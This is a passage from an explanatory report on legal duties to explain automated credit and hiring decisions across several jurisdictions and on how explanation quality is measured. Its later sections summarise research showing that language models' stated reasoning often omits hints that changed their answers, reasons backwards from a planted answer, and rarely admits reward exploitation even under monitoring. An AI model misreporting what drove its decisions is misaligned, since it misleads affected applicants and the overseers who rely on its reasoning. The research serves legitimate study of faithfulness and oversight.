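The human review could matter more to the applicant than the notice. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. For the Hindi application, this seems to require someone who can read it, or at least a reliable translation. But the deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the applicant cannot sue under the act if it refuses. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. The department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, as Crenshaw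 reports.

A lender can combine the Colorado disclosure with its federal adverse action notice if the combined document satisfies both laws. Loan applicants would therefore get specific reasons under ECOA even if Colorado dropped that requirement from its final rules. ECOA does not give rejected job applicants the same right, so the wording of Colorado's rules matters more to them.

### California's rules on automated decisions

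California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when a business makes a significant decision using a system's output without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, human involvement means that the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The officer in the Hindi case would probably fail that test, as under the GDPR. With a good translation and enough time, the officer could pass it, and the applicant would then have no right to an explanation under these rules.

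Where the rules apply, a person can ask what the system was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The answer must be specific to their case and include the parameters behind the output, but it need not give a ranked list of principal reasons. Before using the system, the business must also explain how it works and offer a way to opt out or, in some cases, an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

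The rules cover only businesses above certain sizes, such as those with annual revenue over about $28 million. California's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by federal financial-privacy law, which includes much of what a bank holds about a loan applicant. The rules will therefore probably matter more to employees, tenants and students than to borrowers.

### What banks owe their supervisors

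Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to rely on them. They need a different kind of explanation, which the applicant may never see.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) includes explainability in *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. Ammerman notes in *Model Risk Governance for Financial Institutions* that the 2017 version applies only to deposit-taking institutions. Under the new guideline, a bank must decide how explainable a model needs to be, given the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers who did not build the model must then check that its outputs are appropriately explainable. The guideline sets no minimum level of explainability and does not require the bank to give customers reasons.

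OSFI does not ban models that nobody can fully explain. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has other safeguards or can justify the use. For example, it might limit an LLM to sorting documents or monitor the LLM's recommendations more closely.

Banks asked for more lenient treatment of models they buy, and OSFI largely refused. The letter published with *Guideline E-23* (Munipalle) makes no exception for "black box" models or for vendors that will not share documents. The bank must still obtain adequate documentation. Banks also asked for time to check vendors' updates after putting them into use. OSFI declined to give a general grace period, though a bank may allow limited uses before it finishes its checks. This is difficult for a bank renting an LLM that the provider can change at any time. If a bank buys one company's loan software that runs on another company's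 LLM, OSFI holds the bank responsible for deciding whether the whole arrangement is acceptable.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out similar expectations in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to document how each model works and what its limits are, test its results, and have independent experts challenge it. Banks were to apply the same principles to vendor models and get evidence of how the vendor had designed and tested them. If a vendor kept details secret, the bank would have to rely more on testing the outputs. The agencies appear to have replaced this guidance in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative AI, so a bank should confirm with its supervisor which expectations apply to an LLM. Neither version gives applicants a right to an explanation, and a bank that satisfies its examiners must still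 give applicants the reasons that ECOA requires.

### South Korea, Canada's federal government and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes extra duties on businesses that develop "high-impact" AI or offer products and services based on it. This category includes systems for loan screening and hiring. These businesses must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data, as far as technically feasible. The act also states as a principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of those criteria. This is weaker than a duty to send reasons with every refusal, and the feasibility condition gives LLM providers an obvious defence. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. If a decision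 is fully automated, the Personal Information Protection Act gives the person a firmer right to request an explanation.

Canada's federal departments have a more demanding duty under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients or assessments that contribute to those decisions, so the duty applies even when a human makes the final decision. The directive does not cover banks, private employers or provincial governments. When a department refuses a benefit or service, it must explain in plain language what role the system played, which data and criteria it used, what output it produced, and the principal factors that led to the decision. A more general explanation may be enough for systems with the least impact. Departments must also secure access to proprietary systems for testing and audit, so a department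 should negotiate that access before it buys an LLM.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. On request, it must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The legislation does not explicitly require the organisation to give the person the reasons for the decision in their own case, although it would be hard to contest a decision without them. UK courts may take the CJEU's judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria into account but do not have to follow it.

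| Rule and start date | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Reasons for the individual case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B, since the 1970s | Refusal of credit or other adverse action, with or without AI | Applicant | Specific principal reasons | Yes |
| Colorado: SB 26-189, 1 January 2027 | Adverse decision that a system materially influenced | Affected person | The decision, the system's role, access to details of the system and data, and the person's rights | Not in the statute; yes under the August draft rules |
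| California: automated decision rules, 1 January 2027 | Significant decision without human involvement | Affected person, on request | Purpose, processing, output and use of the output | Partly: how the system produced and the business used the output |
| Canada: OSFI E-23, 1 May 2027 | Use of a model that carries risk for a financial institution | The institution's own staff and OSFI | Explainability suited to the use, limits, testing and monitoring | No |
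| US: bank model-risk guidance, 2011, apparently revised in 2026 | Use of a model within the guidance's scope | The bank's own staff and federal examiners | Design, limits, testing and independent challenge | No |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, 22 January 2026 | High-impact AI | Affected person | Result, main criteria and outline of training data, where feasible | Partly: no duty to send reasons with each refusal |
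| Canada: federal directive, since 2019 | Automated decision or related assessment by a federal department | Client of the department | System's role, data, criteria, output and principal factors | Yes for refusals, with possible exceptions for systems with the least impact |
| UK: amended UK GDPR, February 2026 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Affected person | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved | Not expressly, though arguably necessary to contest the decision |

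## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

These laws require explanations to be "meaningful", "specific" or "clear and comprehensible", but they set no test or pass mark. Researchers test explanations either by changing the input and checking whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies, or by showing explanations to people and recording what they predict, decide or get wrong. The results often disagree, so a regulator can learn very little from a single quality score.

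### Removing the cited evidence

Suppose the lender's model rejects the Hindi application and cites the sentence about the applicant's debts. An engineer can blank out that sentence and run the application again. If the sentence mattered, the model should be less likely to reject the application. The engineer can also keep that sentence and blank out everything else. If the sentence was enough on its own, the model should still reject the application.

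In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned these checks into two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the original output when the engineer removes the cited passage. Sufficiency is the fall when only the cited passage remains. If the model refuses with a probability of 0.90 on the full application, 0.35 without the debts and 0.80 with the debts alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, under this definition, low sufficiency. The *ERASER* benchmark contains seven text collections, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer.

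A lender that rents its model may see only the answers and not the probabilities. It can use the simpler versions in Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), *Lost in Interpretation*, which count how often the output flips:

Comprehensiveness = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ with Eᵢ masked)]

Sufficiency = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ with everything except Eᵢ masked)]

Here N is the number of inputs, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for input i, and Eᵢ is the set of words the explanation cites. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. A placeholder token replaces each masked word, so the text keeps its length. If masking the cited words changes 46 of 100 outputs, comprehensiveness is 0.46. If the cited words alone reproduce 39 of the 100 outputs, sufficiency is 0.39.

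Higher scores are better on both of these measures, whereas in ERASER a lower sufficiency score is better. Anyone who reports a score should therefore state which version it is. Counting flips also hides partial effects. If masking the debts cuts the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.55, the most likely answer is still a refusal and the count stays the same.

A comprehensiveness of 0.46 is hard to interpret without a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues also scored words picked at random, which shows how much deleting that many words disturbs the model, whichever words they are. An LLM may also change its answer even when nothing is deleted. If 8 of the 100 unmasked applications get a different answer on a second run, the deletions probably didn't cause all 46 flips. An explanation that cites the whole application would score very well on both measures, so to compare methods fairly, DeYoung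 and colleagues limited each one to about as many words as people had marked.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for a true explanation. In the public housing case from Arunkumar V's study, the family's assets and their existing home each barred them from admission. If the explanation cites only the assets, masking them doesn't change the refusal, because the home still bars the family, so the case adds nothing to comprehensiveness. But the assets alone are enough for a refusal, so the case counts in full towards sufficiency. Banerjee and colleagues treat this combination as a sign that the model is justifying its answer after the fact, and they found it when models explained non-English text in English. It can also mean that the explanation gave one true reason and left out another, a fault the family would equally want to know about.

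### Why masked text can mislead

A model is trained on ordinary text, almost none of which resembles a loan application full of placeholders. Its output may therefore change because the text is unusual rather than because the evidence was removed. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) calls this the out-of-distribution problem.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) shows that models trained only on normal text can perform badly on masked text. When every word is masked, a model can do no better than always giving the most common answer, and these models did worse than that. Adding masked examples to their training solved the problem without making them less accurate on normal text, but a deployer can rarely retrain a model it rents.

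A test of an explanation's faithfulness can replace the words the explanation cites with other plausible words, instead of masking or deleting them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared the two approaches on a Gemma model tuned to follow instructions. Texts with masked or deleted words often registered as out of distribution for the model, while texts that an editing program had rewritten did not.

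The score also depends on how much a factor is changed. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested this at the bank BNY. They asked models to make a decision and name the three factors that had influenced it most, then changed one factor at a time. On two Claude models, replacing the top-ranked factor with a very different value changed the decision 61.5% of the time on average, while blanking it out changed the decision 53.1% of the time. Replacing it with a similar value had less effect than using a very different one. A lender could make income look decisive by testing a tenfold rise, or irrelevant by testing a 2% rise, so its report should list the changes it tested along with the score.

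### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation should also help someone predict what the model would do in a similar case. An applicant who learns that the model refused their application because of high debts should be able to predict that it would approve a similar person with lower debts. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation makes such predictions more accurate.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure it with a second model, the predictor. The predictor sees a question, the first model's answer and a related question, and guesses how the first model will answer the related one. It then guesses with the first model's explanation as well. The improvement depends on how much room there was to improve, so they divide by that:

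Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, because errors fall from 30 in every 100 guesses to 20. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative number means that the explanation misled the predictor. A rise from 94% to 96% also gives a gain of one third, but with 100 test cases it comes from only two more correct guesses. A lender whose model is already easy to predict therefore needs many more test cases.

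The result also depends on the choice of related questions. Changing one detail at a time can miss the way details combine, while random edits can create impossible cases, such as a patient whose records contradict each other. If the related question is too different from the original, the predictor needs knowledge that no explanation would contain. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. Predicting the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing the weight it assigns to a dollar bill. Their test uses pairs of real records, such as those of heart patients, employees and bank customers, that differ in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models they tested improved the predictions.

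Using real records makes the test realistic but preserves the correlations in the data. Suppose most of the lender's Hindi applications come from one district, and the model marks applicants down for writing in Hindi. An explanation that attributed refusals to the district would predict most real refusals correctly but be wrong about the cause. To separate the effects of language and district, the lender would need some Hindi applications from other districts and some English ones from that district, even if it had to write them itself.

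### Stability

An applicant who asks twice should get the same reasons, but a language model's explanations can vary between runs or when somebody rephrases the request. One simple measure of stability is the percentage of pairs of explanations that give the same main reason. If the lender generates ten explanations of the same refusal, and seven give the debts as the main reason while three give the employment history, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, so the stability is 53%.

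Pawar and colleagues tried 13 ways of asking models for the top three factors. In a task that matched clients with financial advisers, a measure of instability fell from 0.929 to 0.235 when models had to choose factors from a fixed list instead of using their own words. But a fixed list may leave out the real reason, as the standard codes did in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit.

A model's explanation can change when the request is reworded, even if its answer stays the same. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) used three styles of prompt to ask models whether two database records described the same thing. The models' accounts of what would have changed the answer often disagreed across the styles. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had models rate how unpleasant they found a task, then let them use a tool that altered the context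 but not the model's functional state. The ratings should have stayed the same, but all four models failed the test, with Claude Opus 4.5's average rating falling from 4.00 to 2.55.

These tests need care because two prompts with the same meaning may produce different predictions, and asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* raises both problems and concludes that existing faithfulness tests do not suit a model's explanations of its own answers. A less drastic remedy is to compare only runs that reached the same decision, because the reasons should differ if one run approves the loan and another refuses it. Stable reasons may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same inaccurate account every time.

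### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Using language models in place of human participants is cheap, but it can exaggerate how much explanations help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 yes/no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. When Hong and Roth gave two language models a larger set of questions, explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30. The models could decline to guess, which may account for part of the difference between their gains and the volunteers'.

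*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar gap when people tried to tell AI-written text from human writing. With ordinary explanations, a language model standing in for the participants was right 76.4% of the time. Human participants were right 51.2% to 55.2% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 50.2% when they saw no explanation. A lender should therefore not substitute another LLM for its loan officers when testing whether explanations help them.

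For the officer, noticing when the model is wrong matters more than predicting what it will do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how well people notice such errors, using 125 high-school graduates in five groups of 25. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were too hard for most participants to check the answers themselves. One group saw the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before answering.

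| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that people who saw only the argument for an answer had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer as people who saw both sides (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Most of the extra acceptance went to correct answers, and the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong ones by about four points, well within the margin of error. Even the best groups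 judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

People were also poor judges of which explanations described how the model reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding this in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written them afterwards. They rated the chain of thought, which the answering model had produced, helpful in only 56.5%. In a satisfaction survey, loan officers would probably also favour explanations that don't describe how the model reached its answer.

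There is also good evidence that explanations can improve people's decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its predictions. They also overcame more of its wrong predictions (47.5% against 27.5%). The differences among the study's four kinds of support were large (an epsilon-squared of 0.254, on a scale from 0 to 1).

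The conflict may arise because participants could check the answers in only one of the two tasks. An LSAT question typically contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare the explanation with the text. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants could not check. If this is the reason, the same explanation could help an officer who reads Hindi find a mistake and make an officer who doesn't read Hindi more confident in that mistake.

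Other results fit this account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed that an explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both give the reader something to check. For the officer, the equivalent of a source would be the relevant passages of the application with a reliable translation.

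Professional training may not be enough by itself for people to benefit from a model's advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* studied physicians working on radiology cases. Compared with no advice, a model's standard advice raised their accuracy by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was statistically significant, although the format of the advice made a large difference overall.

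Developers can also train a model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. In the study on AI-written text, explanations trained on records of human decisions raised accuracy to 63.8%. The records had to come from real people, since training on decisions simulated by an LLM gave only 55.2%. This training also requires a known right answer for each case, which a lender lacks for most of the applicants it refused because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

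### What legal experts thought of explanations

An explanation can be accurate and easy to follow but still of little use in a dispute. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) approached about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the team held six follow-up interviews. The experts acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser and assessed explanations of why a model had refused a customer credit. The model was not an LLM but a random forest, a conventional statistical model that combines many decision trees.

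Everyone saw a chart of the factors that mattered most across all customers, made with a scoring method called SHAP. They found it unhelpful for understanding the decision and for contesting it, mainly because it contained nothing about the individual customer. Each expert also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal:

- A SHAP chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered this customer's risk score. Opinion was evenly divided on whether the customer could use it to contest the refusal. The experts strongly doubted that it could show whether the decision was lawful and fair.
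- A table of altered applications that the model would have approved, made with a method called DICE. A small majority thought this suitable for contesting the refusal, but the experts considered it inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness. One thought it "great to make a customer happy" but could not see how it would reveal discrimination.
- A pair of rules, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval, made with a method called LORE. The experts were undecided or negative about its use for contesting, and disagreed about whether it could show that the decision was lawful.

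No method satisfied the experts on every point. Several wanted plain text alongside the charts, and some wanted a justification for the decision as well as an account of how the model reached it. Their answers hardly changed when the refusal was a mistake. One expert thought customers could contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation", because it at least showed them where to inquire further.

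The study was too small to rank the methods, with nine participants, only four of whom saw the rules. It also recorded what experts expected, not whether real customers contested decisions more successfully. Its most useful finding is that the experts judged the same explanation differently depending on what the customer needed to do with it.

### Matching the measures to the law's aims

These aims also help interpret results when two measures disagree. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of picking out the important words in film reviews. One used attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how it combines information from different words, and the other used LIME, a method that tests many altered copies of the text. The attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME's choices had higher comprehensiveness (0.187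 against 0.129). LIME would therefore be the better guide to what drove the output, although the attention weights would make a more convincing explanation.

Two tests of influence can rank the same factors differently. Pawar and colleagues scored each cited factor by how often changing it changed the output, and by how often keeping only that factor preserved the output. In the adviser task, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. A refused applicant usually needs the first ranking, because it shows which changes might lead to approval. An auditor who wants to know whether the model would refuse people on one ground alone needs the second.

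| Measure | Legal aim it serves best | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Contesting: the cited evidence affected the result | The reason may be unlawful, or the cited passage may be far longer than necessary |
| Sufficiency | Auditing: the cited evidence was enough by itself | The explanation may omit other grounds that were also enough |
| Simulatability, tested on people | Understanding: readers can tell how the model treats similar cases | The explanation may name something that merely goes along with the real cause |
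| Stability | Auditing: the lender's records do not depend on when or how someone asked | The reasons may be consistently wrong |
| Errors caught by reviewers | Contesting: human review can correct a bad decision | Reviewers may be catching errors without any help from the explanation |

Someone contesting a decision also needs to know whether the explanation omits any reasons, which a score for the cited evidence may not reveal. Pawar and colleagues compared the three facts each model cited with the facts it left out. In 57.6% of the adviser choices, at least one uncited fact, when changed, altered the choice more often than the weakest cited fact did. A US lender whose explanations had similar omissions might violate Regulation B's rule against omitting a principal reason, even if every reason in its notice was true.

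An auditor also needs the scores broken down by group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review evidence that explanations tend to be less accurate for minorities, which an average over all applicants would hide. They also describe how two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic could both be approved while the model penalises one of them more heavily for debt. Comparing explanations might expose this difference, which approval rates would not show. Finding no difference would prove much less, because developers can build discriminatory models that post-hoc methods make look fair. Regulators can use such methods to find problems, but Popoola and Sheppard conclude that the methods can never certify that a model's decision process is fair.

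## Can a model's own stated reasons be relied on?

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it for one. In the Hindi case, the two lines of English the loan officer read may have come from the same model that recommended the refusal. That would make them a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a model gives for its own output. Many current models also write a chain of thought before they answer.

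Both kinds of text read like a person's account of a decision, and researchers often treat them that way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. It classified 217 of them as depending on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

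### How a model produces its reasons

A model's stated reasons may be accurate, but nothing in its training or text generation ensures that they are. The model writes its reasons as it writes everything else, one token at a time. Training makes some outputs more likely, such as those that people rate as helpful or that end in a correct answer, but it doesn't normally check a stated reason against the calculation that produced the answer. Developers can't easily add that check because they can't read the calculation.

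Reasons a model gives after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. If the lender's model writes "refuse" and an engineer then asks why, the model produces text that would plausibly follow a refusal of this application. Another model could produce similar text. Barez and colleagues give an example from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but did not mention the lookup.

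Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model processes that text along with the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information passing from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. But the application is in the prompt, so information can also pass directly from it to the answer. The home district could lower the probability of approval this way while the reasoning discusses only the debts.

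A model can also reason backwards from an answer. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had started from the hint and picked an intermediate value of 0.8 to produce that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also notes earlier findings that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

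### The first experiments

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed justifications for the wrong option.

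Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut Claude's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, it probably didn't depend on that half. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect of these changes varied substantially from task to task.

A reader can sometimes tell without an experiment that a model's stated reasons are unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a solution in which a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction. The final answer is right, but the written steps do not lead to it. A loan officer could look for similar unexplained changes, such as a recommendation that uses a different income figure from the one in the reasoning.

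### Tests on reasoning models

Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought doesn't necessarily reveal what influenced the answer. Anthropic also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

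Young extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 cases, and a Claude model judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

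| Hint planted with the question | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A data label marks this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target option to first place, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. Results from the other five suggest that social pressure appears in a model's reasoning less often than rule-breaking does. In lending, a note in the file saying "a senior colleague already recommended refusal" could therefore affect the output without appearing in the stated reasons.

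The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit and the judges may have applied different standards. When Young used keyword searches and a panel of other models instead of a Claude judge, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search may have counted any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge required the reasoning to show that the answer relied on the professor. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable amount dangerous.

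In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the user-facing final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one option, so many final answers may have left out the hint only because they were brief. Either way, someone who read only the final answer, as the officer in the Hindi case does, would usually have seen no mention of the hint.

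A model may also be less likely to mention an influence in its reasoning if the influence seems helpful. Young describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A lending model might likewise not mention a shortcut that usually gives the right answer, even if using it is unlawful.

### When the influence comes from a document

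A lender's model typically receives the application from a database or document store, whereas most hint tests put the hint in the user's own message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights. The researchers asked the models for views on contested questions, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put information about the user's preferences, with identical wording, in either the user's message or the result of a software tool. Some versions stated the preference outright, while in others the model had to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

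Gema and colleagues then measured how many of the answers that matched the preference had reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. On all 15 models, this share was lower when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

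Some of these silent answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, since only 43% to 58% of answers matched it in each condition. If information from a tool influences the model less, more of the matches would be coincidental, which could explain part of the gap. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without the information, but they didn't test whether the preference caused each answer. The result is still a warning for lenders, because clues such as a home district or a language usually appear in documents, and the model has to infer what they imply about the applicant.

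### When the reasoning affects the answer

A model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports evidence that written reasoning affects the answer more on problems that require more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether they change what follows, also links this effect to task difficulty.

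A difficult tax calculation may therefore leave a more informative chain of thought than a lending recommendation. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* had models approve or refuse mortgages in a single step, with no written reasoning. If a lender's model could have made the same recommendation without its reasoning, the reasoning may have had little effect on the recommendation. Where the provider allows it, an engineer could check this by running the model with the reasoning switched off, or with a false statement inserted into the reasoning.

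Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which leading models answered "yes" when asked whether X was greater than Y and again when asked whether Y was greater than X, and wrote reasoning to support each answer. In the paper's own experiments, which alter a prompt to test an explanation, the chain of thought sometimes omitted important parts of the decision. A lender could run a similar check by asking its model to compare two applicants, then asking again with their order reversed.

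### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

The hint tests are designed to find failures, and they work only when the model follows the hint. As models get better at resisting hints, the tests produce fewer usable cases. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured how much a self-explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers, using the normalised simulatability gain described in the previous section.

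Mayne and colleagues turned seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether the patient in a short profile had heart disease. Five models, some also among the 18 under test, predicted the tested models' answers. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model under test, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains were 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. The conclusion was the same with chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

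This is good evidence that self-explanations carry useful information, but the gain could also have a less impressive cause. A sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help with predictions regardless of who wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
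|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, and the differences were statistically clear but small. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. However, a model with no access to the decision could provide about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what made the explanations useful was probably general good sense about the task.

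Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle did not depend on sex, but the sex of the victims had changed its decision. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

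The misleading explanations did not seem to reflect a general tendency to hide bias. In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made them more common, but changing sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. The average gain was only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes data, so a lender cannot assume that a good score on one task will carry over to another.

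The study also used short profiles with a fixed set of features, not long documents, and its predictors were language models. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far less from explanations than the models did. A reason that predicts a refusal may only be correlated with the actual cause, as the home district could be in the lender's Hindi applications. Mayne and colleagues themselves warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

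### Do standard tests suit self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper, argues against using existing faithfulness tests on self-explanations. It mainly criticises tests that remove or change the words an explanation cites. These tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and the paper argues that language models violate all of them.

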